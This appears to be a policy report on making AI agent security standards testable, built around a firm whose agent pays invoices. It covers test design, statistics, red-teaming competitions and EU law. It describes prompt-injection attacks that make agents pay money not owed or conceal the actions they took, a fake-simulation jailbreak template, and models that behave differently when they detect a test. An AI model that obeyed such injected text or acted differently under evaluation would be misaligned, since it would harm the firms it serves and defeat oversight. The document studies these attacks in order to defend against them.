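The firm could retrain the model on the invoices it misread, but this changes weights that other tasks use. A fix for Danish invoices might cause errors in Dutch ones. Changes to code can also cause errors elsewhere, but a programmer can usually find which functions depend on the changed line. After retraining, the firm has to repeat all its tests, including those unrelated to the fault.

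### Three ways to make "withstand" checkable

ETSI's provision also covers unexpected inputs and system failure, which are fairly easy to test. The firm could write, "If the model's output doesn't fit the required format, or the inference server doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the harness shall not request payment and shall pass the invoice to a person." An assessor can check this by sending a blank page and a 300-page contract, then unplugging the server.

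A requirement about attacks has to name the attack and the harm. In the examples below, a hostile email leads to a payment the firm doesn't owe.

1. Process requirement: "Before putting the agent into service, and after any change to its model or instructions, the firm shall have an independent tester spend five days trying to make it pay money that the firm doesn't owe. The firm shall record what it did about each success."
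2. Outcome requirement: "When an assessor sends 1,000 hostile emails that the firm has not seen, the agent shall request a wrong payment in response to no more than five."
3. Design requirement: "The payment server shall release a payment only if it matches a delivered, unpaid order or a person has approved it, whatever the model outputs."

Meeting the process requirement proves that somebody looked for attacks and that the firm responded. A good tester may find an attack that nobody had thought to list. But the firm could hire a tester who only replays old public attacks, or it could answer every finding with "risk accepted". A report with no findings may mean that the system is strong or that the tester is weak. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing shows only that the attacks someone tried have failed. ETSI's provisions on testing are process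 requirements and don't set a method or a pass mark.

The outcome requirement gives the firm a number to compare between models and lets it choose how to reach the target. But the number describes only how the agent handled those 1,000 emails. If the firm gets hold of the assessor's collection, it can train the model to resist those emails and few others. An agent that never pays anyone would also pass, so the requirement needs a second condition, such as "and shall correctly process at least 950 of 1,000 genuine invoices". A failure rate also describes accidents better than attacks, because an attacker who discovers one of the five emails that work will keep sending it.

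The design requirement covers emails that nobody has written yet, as long as the payment server's code is correct and the agent has no other route to the bank. CaMeL's rule that an email can't alter the plan is also a design requirement. The firm could meet such a requirement with little effort by forbidding something the agent could never do, such as deleting a payroll database it can't reach. It could also undermine the check by letting the model write the delivery records, since a hostile email could then get the model to record a false delivery that matches a false invoice. The requirement also doesn't prevent harms it doesn't mention, such as telling one supplier another's prices.

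The firm should use a design requirement for payments, because they could do the worst harm and ordinary software can control them. It also needs a process requirement to look for harms and routes to harm that its staff missed. An outcome requirement suits work that no simple rule can check, such as reading the amount on an invoice.

### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification could in principle give stronger evidence than any of these tests. It is a mathematical proof that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as:

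∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property that the output must have. A proof shows that the property holds for every input in X, not just the one x that a test checks. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each layer can produce. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds y₁ and y₂. The sum is 2x₁, so it also lies between −2 and 2, but the simplest method treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and calculates a range of −4 to 4. That method therefore can't prove the property "the output stays below 3", even though it is true.

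These overestimates can build up from layer to layer. Better methods track how the values are related, which takes more time and memory. A verifier can also split the inputs into smaller sets and check each one, but the number of sets may grow exponentially. For a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

An annual competition gives a good picture of the sizes involved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 553 networks and 3,618 problems. These are some of them:

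| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable for a given range of positions and speeds |
| Small image classifiers built as transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes very slightly |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays within a range, or moves in the right direction |
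| Generator of road images | Up to 68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at about the requested distance |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same when selected pixels change |

A network is on this list because someone posed the problem, whether or not any tool solved it, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing for it. The transformers matter most here because language models use the same architecture. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that the team behind these networks deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The networks have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

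Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two GPUs, which roughly halved the peak memory each one needed, but this method gave much looser ranges on deeper networks. A second method gave exact results but saved only 34% to 39% of the memory. These savings are far too small for a language model with 100 billion parameters, which is about 700 times as large as VGG-16.

AI may speed up progress on the tools. Over two months, Claude wrote most of the verifier that came second in 2026. But even with a faster verifier, researchers still need a property worth proving. An image usually keeps its meaning when each pixel changes slightly, whereas adding "not" to an email can reverse its meaning. Kezins and colleagues say that researchers still lack a workable definition of a "small change" to text that preserves its meaning.

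They tried to avoid this problem with three filters for toxic text, the largest built on a model with eight billion parameters. They verified only the last step, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter and drew boxes around the resulting points. For each box, they calculated the lowest value that the last step could produce before converting it to a score:

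z<sub>min</sub> = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The wᵢ are the weights of the last step, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits in direction i, and b is a constant. If even the lowest value counts as toxic, the filter catches everything in the box. All three filters failed, however Kezins and colleagues drew the boxes.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a box may also contain points that no text could produce, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a failing point back into words. A pass would also have proved little, since a single box for the largest filter captured only 23% of the toxic texts they had set aside for checking.

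*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a paper from October 2026, looks for guarantees in formal language theory, but it still describes the opacity of language models as a fundamental challenge for certification.

A baseline can't sensibly require a proof that a language model withstands hostile text, but it could require a proof that a small network with numerical inputs has a clearly defined property. The proof should name the software that runs the network, because Ladner and colleagues found that rounding can change the result in borderline cases.

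### What aviation and road vehicles do

Safety engineers in other industries already write requirements for learned components, and they start by limiting the conditions in which a component may operate. EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within a "declared operational domain". For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, the domain might be daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and paved runways. The developer has to show that the data represent those conditions, that the model works on new examples, and that someone will notice if its performance declines in service.

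Aviation rules for machine learning are still unfinished. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* explains that certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning. The EU regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance in June 2026. The November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA puts systems that act with little or no human involvement in a separate level.

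For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera and the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in vehicles. It calls for a structured argument that the AI is safe enough, supported by evidence about its requirements, data, training, tests and behaviour after release.

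Because no specification will describe every correct output, EASA and the two ISO documents rely instead on evidence about a bounded environment. Defining that environment is hard even for aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the operational domain a key remaining challenge, and says EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned part.

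It is much harder for a general-purpose agent. A coding assistant may read any website, in any language, and its environment changes whenever someone connects a new tool. Its inputs can also come from an attacker who, unlike a natural hazard such as fog, can search for the one sentence that deceives the model. The rarity of such sentences in ordinary text therefore gives little protection.

The invoice agent's inputs are easier to limit. The firm could have the agent process only invoices that are in euros, written in German or English, and no longer than ten pages, and have the harness send everything else to a person. This should reduce accidental errors, but an invoice that meets these limits can still contain hostile text.

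EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, EASA wants a level of qualification that matches the risk. When an invoice matches an order, the amount the invoice agent reads falls under the first case, because the payment server ignores it and uses the amount in the order.

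### What counts as a vulnerability

Ordinary software flaws get a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that vendors and customers can refer to the same flaw. NVIDIA argues that these numbers should generally go to the software around a model, not the model itself. To decide whether a model should get one, it asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether a number would help users fix that particular model. NVIDIA thinks the answers are almost always no, because any model that accepts unlimited queries is open to the same families of attack. Its one possible exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, since users could identify and remove that specific file.

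This division of responsibility suits NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, but current practice is similar. Minutes of the CVE Board record its AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications of models. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) from its policy on CVE numbers and directs people to other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. Flaws in an agent's ordinary software do get CVE numbers. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists one that could leak data from the coding agent Claude Code and is fixed by updating to version 2.0.65.

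In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by contrast, the security company Palo Alto Networks argues that existing vulnerability-sharing schemes leave out attacks on the model itself because they assume a flaw that a patch or a new setting can fix. It wants the schemes to cover these attacks too. MITRE has begun to include them in its related catalogue of general weakness types, where *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four types, including failure to neutralise input used in prompts. But MITRE noted in April 2026 that it was still hard to tell attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

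Someone who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 17% explained which AI reports they accept, 44% didn't mention AI, and 39% rejected AI reports or had no channel for them. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, but the policy doesn't have to cover the model's behaviour.

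One attack may also work on several companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that recipients don't share reports with other groups by default, so the person who found the flaw has to contact each company. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name or left further details to free text. Developers also need the version and how the person accessed the model. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations.

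They also use the broader word "flaw" for anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or undesirable effects. That definition is good for collecting reports but too broad for setting a deadline for fixes, because the firm would never finish if every misread invoice counted as a vulnerability.

### What counts as a patch

A programmer can often show that a patch to ordinary software removes the cause of a fault. If someone reports that a model follows instructions in a hostile email, its publisher can retrain it, but the new version might ignore that email and still follow a reworded one. New instructions or an extra filter may have the same weakness, so removing the agent's permission to take the harmful action is more reliable.

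ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. The publisher of an open-weight model can release new weights but can't update copies that people have already downloaded. If the invoice firm has trained its copy further, it will have to repeat that training on the new version. A vendor that hosts a model on its own servers may change it without the customer noticing. ETSI recommends that developers give operators a preview or let them choose a fixed version.

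The firm could define both terms for its own purposes:

1. The firm shall treat as a vulnerability any input that leads the agent to request a forbidden action at least once in 20 attempts.
2. The IT manager shall record the input, the model's hash, the version of its instructions, its settings and its tools.
3. Within 14 days, the firm shall either remove the agent's permission to take that action or change the system and retest it.
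4. The retest shall include the original input, 200 reworded versions and 500 ordinary invoices.

The reworded versions test whether the fix covers more than the reported sentence, and the ordinary invoices test whether it broke anything else. The firm could still game the fourth line by changing only the punctuation in each version, so someone who didn't make the fix should write the versions.

### Leaving the model outside the trusted part

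Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure could break the security of the whole system. They try to keep the trusted part small, because they have to examine everything in it. If the invoice firm leaves the model out of the trusted part, its payment rules have to hold even when the model's output is as harmful as possible. The firm then has to trust only the payment server, the harness, the ledger, the login system and a few people.

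This reduces the damage from the model's failures, though it doesn't make the model easier to specify. The firm can also replace the model without proving again that its payment limits work, though it still has to check that the new model reads invoices well. The case for this design is strong wherever a short program can recognise a harmful action.

The objection is that people use agents for decisions that a short program can't make, such as whether a supplier's reason for splitting a bill makes sense. A coding assistant is a harder case because its output is a program, and no simple check can decide whether a program does what the user wanted and nothing else. A sandbox limits the damage while the assistant works, but people eventually run the code outside it, and reviewers who can't keep up with the code are in practice trusting the model.

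The firm can measure its trust in the agent by how much money it is willing to risk. Suppose it lets the agent approve invoices that have no matching order, up to 200 euros each and 1,000 euros a day. If four of the ten invoices that people now check each day are that small, the change saves 20 minutes a day, or 15 euros at a labour cost of 45 euros an hour. A theft of the full 1,000 euros in one day would cancel the savings from about 67 working days. The firm should probably keep the human check, especially since an attacker who succeeds once will try again the next day.

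The same calculation could favour the coding assistant. If it saves a programmer two hours a day and works on a copy of the code without access to customers' data, the savings are larger and the immediate loss is smaller. A standard could allow that use and set design requirements for the sandbox and for who may release the code. It would have to rely on testing and measured failure rates for the quality of the code, and it should state that this evidence is weaker.

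## Testing whether a system meets the standard

An assessor can check some of the invoice firm's requirements in minutes but can only estimate whether the system meets others. An assessor who has read the payment server's code needs only two requests to check the 5,000-euro payment limit. To estimate how often hostile emails deceive the model, the assessor has to send many of them and count how many succeed.

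| What the assessor examines | How | What could make the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | Sends requests at the limit and just below it | A change to the payment server's code or settings |
| Keys and tokens | Tries an expired token and one meant for another server | A change to the authorisation server |
| Network rules | Tries to connect out of the sandbox | A change to either firewall |
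| Reading of invoices | Runs a sample of invoices with known answers | A change to the model, its instructions or the kind of invoice |
| Resistance to hostile text | Runs a sample of hostile emails | Any of those changes, or a new method of attack |
| Human approvers | Puts false invoices in their queue | New staff, more work or a different screen |

### How ETSI assesses conformity

Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a system meets a standard. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), divides it into five steps: choosing what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing whether the evidence is good enough, deciding, and issuing a statement. A requirement can be as exact as "2 m ± 5 cm" or as general as "safe", and general requirements leave much more to the assessor's judgement.

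TS 104 216, the companion to ETSI's AI baseline, should reduce that discretion. ETSI describes it in one sentence, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the baseline's provisions. The trade association techUK listed it as still in development in its summary of the baseline, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The best guide to how it may work is the document that ETSI published in 2021 for connected devices such as door locks and cameras. It contains test cases and criteria for each provision, and an assessment goes roughly like this:

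1. The manufacturer fills in a conformance statement, which ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes as a checklist of what the product implements.
2. The manufacturer adds the details a tester needs, such as network addresses and time limits.
3. A test laboratory works through the test cases. A "conceptual" test examines the design on paper, and a "functional" test tries it out on the device.
4. The laboratory assigns a verdict.

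The laboratory does both kinds of test for the ban on shared default passwords. It does only the conceptual test for eight of the 16 provisions on software updates, so the verdict on those eight depends on the manufacturer's description. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security nevertheless thinks the method makes results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*.

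The same method would make "withstand adversarial AI attacks" at least partly testable. In the second step, the invoice firm could state that an outsider may send up to 100 emails, that the harm is a request to pay money the firm doesn't owe, and that fewer than one hostile email in 1,000 should cause it. The conceptual test would check whether the firm's defences could plausibly achieve this, and the functional test would measure whether they do. But a firm that sets its own numbers can pick easy ones. TS 104 216, or an overlay, would have to set a minimum for each number, or two systems with the same verdict could offer vastly different protection.

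### How many tests are enough

If each test has the same chance p of a failure, and the tests are independent, then:

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose hostile emails deceive the invoice agent 1% of the time. Its chance of handling 300 such emails without a failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or just under 5%. An assessor who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. In general, n tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/n.

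By the same formula, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The table combines the two calculations.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the assessor can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 emails at that rate | In 500 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
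| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The agent reads 500 emails on an ordinary day, so an attacker could plausibly send it 500 hostile ones. Even a clean result in 3,000 tests would not make the agent safe enough to pay without any further check. At the invoice firm, a wrong request still has to get past the payment server, so 300 tests may be enough to show that false invoices won't overwhelm the approvers. Accidental errors are easier to tolerate. If the agent misread 1% of its 40 invoices a day, it would make two errors a week, and most would cause only a delay.

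A test that tolerates some failures can give the wrong result by chance. For example, a standard might allow an agent no more than five wrong payment requests in response to 1,000 hostile emails, a limit of 0.5%. An agent whose true long-run error rate is 1% would pass that test about 7% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it 38% of the time. A firm that wants its agent to pass reliably therefore needs an error rate well below the limit.

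The same arithmetic applies to tests of human approvers. The firm planned to put two false invoices a month in the approval queue. If the approvers catch all 24 in a year, the head of accounts can conclude only that they miss fewer than about 12% of false invoices.

Running 3,000 test emails at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours on one server. Writing 3,000 different hostile emails is harder, and a tester may be tempted to reword a few good ones. But the assessor could learn little more from 300 rewordings of each of ten emails than from ten tests, and ten tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

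### Attackers who adapt

Those figures assume that future hostile emails will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker chooses which emails to send. Suppose one hostile email in 100,000 works, and works every time. A test with 3,000 random emails has only a 3% chance of including such an email. An attacker who finds one by practising on a copy of the model can succeed on the first attempt.

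In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, demonstrated the problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to this kind of attack. The tests used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest attack already in the collection succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the invoice firm's software.

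Repeated attempts also helped the attackers, raising the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been nearly 100%. The agent carried out some tasks far more readily than others, which the average doesn't show.

An assessor should run each hostile email several times and report each email's results separately. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every email works once in 100 attempts, or that one email in 100 always works. The second case is worse, because an attacker can reuse that email. CAISI also recommends separate figures for each kind of harm, because sending a harmless message to a stranger matters far less than running a stranger's program.

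That model is long out of date, so the percentages don't show how current models would perform. The method is still worth copying, because a developer can score well on a test that uses only known attacks by blocking just those attacks.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger exercise, a public competition run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a comment in a code file. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of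 its summary.

An assessor who reads only the agent's answers would miss attacks like these. For the invoice agent, the evidence should come from the payment server's log of requests.

Attackers broke every model at least once. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

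The organisers later reran a selection of successful attacks. For each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had broken it worked again. For Opus 4.5, the 0.5% rate measures how hard it was to find a working attack, while the rerun rate of 50% or more measures how reliably an attack worked once found. A standard that limits the first rate gives little assurance against a fraudster who already has a working attack.

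Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also count every failed attempt by a beginner, and nobody could adapt an attack over several turns, so a patient expert might succeed more often than the average participant did.

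Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An assessor should therefore collect attacks that have beaten the most resistant models available, because easy attacks could make a mediocre model look strong.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help customers choose between models. They are probably more useful for that than for forecasting losses. The invoice firm couldn't choose a model by its general ability instead, because Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and that link could have been due to chance.

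A published collection of attacks becomes less useful for testing as developers train their models on it. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the company gives developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, holds back the rest, and plans a new competition every quarter. The invoice firm's assessor can likewise keep the hostile emails secret and replace some of them before each assessment.

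### Models that behave differently when tested

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as suppliers called "Test Company A", a mailbox containing only attacks, or payment tools that return unrealistically tidy results. It may then be more careful than it would be in real use. Training on many artificial tests could produce this effect even if the model has no plan to deceive.

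The remedy is to make the test resemble the agent's normal work. The assessor can take a normal day's 500 emails, hide ten hostile ones among them and run them all through the firm's own harness. Using the live system is better still, and accounts staff can cancel any payments the test causes before the money leaves. The assessor can also run the same attacks once in an obviously artificial setting and once in a realistic one. If the agent resists far more of them in the artificial setting, the firm should use only the realistic result.

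Equal results don't prove that the model failed to detect the test, because a model that can recognise careful imitations may show no difference in behaviour. This is another reason for fixed limits outside the model. An assessor can test those limits by replacing the model with a small program that returns hostile values, so the payment server's response doesn't depend on whether a model detects the test.

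### Who should do the testing

ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment, with the developer's support. It only recommends that the testers be independent and have the right technical skills, though both make a large difference to the result.

One person in the competition wrote all 63 versions of a template that presented the agent with a fake simulation and a control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A tester who didn't think of something similar might have reported that these systems were fairly safe.

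The assessor can measure a tester's skill before relying on a clean report. One way is to have the tester examine a copy of the system that contains ten known weaknesses, such as a missing payment limit or an older model that follows hostile instructions. A tester who finds nine deserves some trust, but if the tester finds only three, a clean report on the real system is weak evidence that it is secure.

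To be independent, a tester shouldn't have built or sold the defences, and its fee shouldn't depend on the verdict. The firm also has to hand over every result, because it could otherwise repeat the test until it passed and report only that result. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, but if the firm hired ten testers to run 300 tests each, the chance of at least one clean report would be about 40%.

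Fully independent testers are hard to find, partly because testers need access that only developers can give. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the competition's scenarios even though their own models were being tested. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names from participants. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the challenges facing a market for independent AI checks and how the government might support the market's quality. A firm of 200 people will probably struggle to judge that quality on its own.

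### Which changes void a result

ETSI says "major" updates should prompt new security tests but doesn't define "major", so the firm needs its own list of changes that void an earlier test result.

| Change | What the firm shall repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights or tokenizer, including a compressed version of the same model | All sampled tests, automated and human |
| New wording in the instructions, or new model settings | All sampled tests, automated and human |
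| New version of the inference server | Automated samples |
| New tool, or a new description of an existing one | All sampled tests, and every check of permissions |
| Wider permission or higher limit | The check of that limit, and a search by human testers for new kinds of harm |
| Narrower permission or lower limit | The check of that limit, and a sample of genuine invoices |
| New code on the payment server | Every check of payment limits |

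A tool's description belongs on the list because the harness puts it into the model's input, where changing a sentence can have the same effect as changing an instruction. Raising a payment limit doesn't alter how often hostile text deceives the model, but it increases the loss from each successful attack. A failure rate that was acceptable with a limit of 200 euros per payment may not be acceptable with a limit of 5,000.

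Human testing costs the most. If each round takes five days and the firm rewords its instructions every month, it will pay for 60 days of testing a year. Collecting the changes into one release each quarter cuts that to 20. Updates to the inference server may fix security flaws, so the firm can't hold them for a quarterly release. The table therefore requires only automated sample tests after these updates. Testing a sample of 300 hostile emails and 500 genuine invoices would take less than seven hours at 30 seconds each, and could run overnight.

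ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) instead sets out automated, continuing assessment. This works very well for checking settings, because a program can compare a payment server's limits with the approved ones every hour. A program can also run a fixed sample of inputs through a model every night. Automated assessment is less suited to finding new attacks, which still requires people with time and imagination.

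### Hosted models that change without notice

The invoice firm's server checks its model's hash before loading it, but a customer that rents a model over the internet has no file to check. The provider may change the weights, the filters or its hidden instructions without changing the model's name, or pass some requests to a different model. Earlier test results may then no longer apply to the system the customer is using.

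This also makes one of ETSI's requirements hard to meet. Operators must tell their users about a model update before it happens, which they can't do if nobody has told them. ETSI only recommends that developers offer versioned access, so a customer who needs it should put it in the contract, along with a notice period and time to test the new version while the old one still runs.

Daily checks can catch some unannounced changes. Suppose the agent normally misreads 2% of invoices, and each night the harness gives it 200 with known answers, drawn at random from a larger pool. An alert set at ten or more errors would go off falsely on fewer than one night in 100, but if the error rate rose to 10%, it would go off on more than 99 nights in 100.

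A drop in resistance to hostile text is harder to spot. If the success rate of attacks rose from 0.1% to 1%, at least one email in a nightly sample of 200 hostile emails would succeed on 87% of nights. But at least one would also succeed on 18% of nights at the old rate. A single success is therefore a reason to run more tests that day, but it doesn't prove that the provider has changed anything.

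A notice period could delay the fix for a dangerous flaw, which the provider should make at once. The contract could therefore allow emergency changes if the provider reports them within 24 hours. After such a change, the customer's payment server could hold every payment for a person's approval until the automated samples have run again.

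## Making the standard binding

The invoice firm can make its own staff follow its baseline, but it has no such power over the company that trained its model or the one that sold it the payment software. Outsiders have a reason to meet a standard only if they lose something by ignoring it.

| Route | Current example | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU's AI Act, for developers of the most capable models | A fine, or restrictions on selling in the EU |
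| Public procurement | Security clauses in US defence contracts | Loss of the contract |
| Export conditions | A US order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Withdrawal of the model |
| Certification | AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents | No certificate to show customers |
| Insurance | Optional exclusions for generative AI in US liability policies | The company pays for its own losses |
| Contract | PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments | Penalties, or no more card payments |

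Export controls can take effect within days. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used them on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That order applied to particular models and set no standard that developers could meet in advance. An export licence could instead carry a published condition, such as requiring a foreign data centre to reach SL3 before it receives American chips.

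### Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores credit or keeps critical infrastructure safe. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting flaws. Where appropriate, their developers must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered model components and inputs designed to deceive the model. The article doesn't specify how resistant a system must be.

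Paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the invoice agent. The article would apply if the firm used the same model to screen job applicants.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must test the model, including with attacks, and must assess and reduce serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. (The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties.)

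The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

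### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that companies had worried about the old date because they lacked standards and technical guidelines. The delay is meant to allow time for these to appear, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

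CEN's standard *prEN 18282* (2026) should explain Article 15's security duties. Its public comment period ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026. It covers threats specific to AI and leaves out conventional cybersecurity, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue. A developer that followed it would still need ordinary controls such as patching and backups. The vote on a related standard for quality management closed in June, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as neither published nor harmonised.

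To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the EU's standards bodies, decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The postponement is reasonable because nobody could yet check compliance consistently. It also means a company buying a CV-sorting tool today can't rely on Article 15 for another year.

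### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, keep a list of software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027.

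The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the notification.

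A company that sells a harness has to meet these requirements, but the invoice firm doesn't if it built its harness only for its own use. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

This law is hard to apply to agents. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, "where applicable". Prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix, so a strict reading would ban almost every agent that reads outside text. The words "where applicable" allow a more sensible reading, under which the manufacturer would comply by limiting what a deceived model can do. The reporting rule is also unclear. If every hostile email that deceives a model counts as an exploited flaw, the manufacturer of a popular product might have to send a warning every day. Regulators could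 solve this by requiring a report only when the deceived model gets past a limit that the manufacturer promised to enforce.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked about outside evaluators and how developers monitor their models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission sends a second request and can then fine it. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

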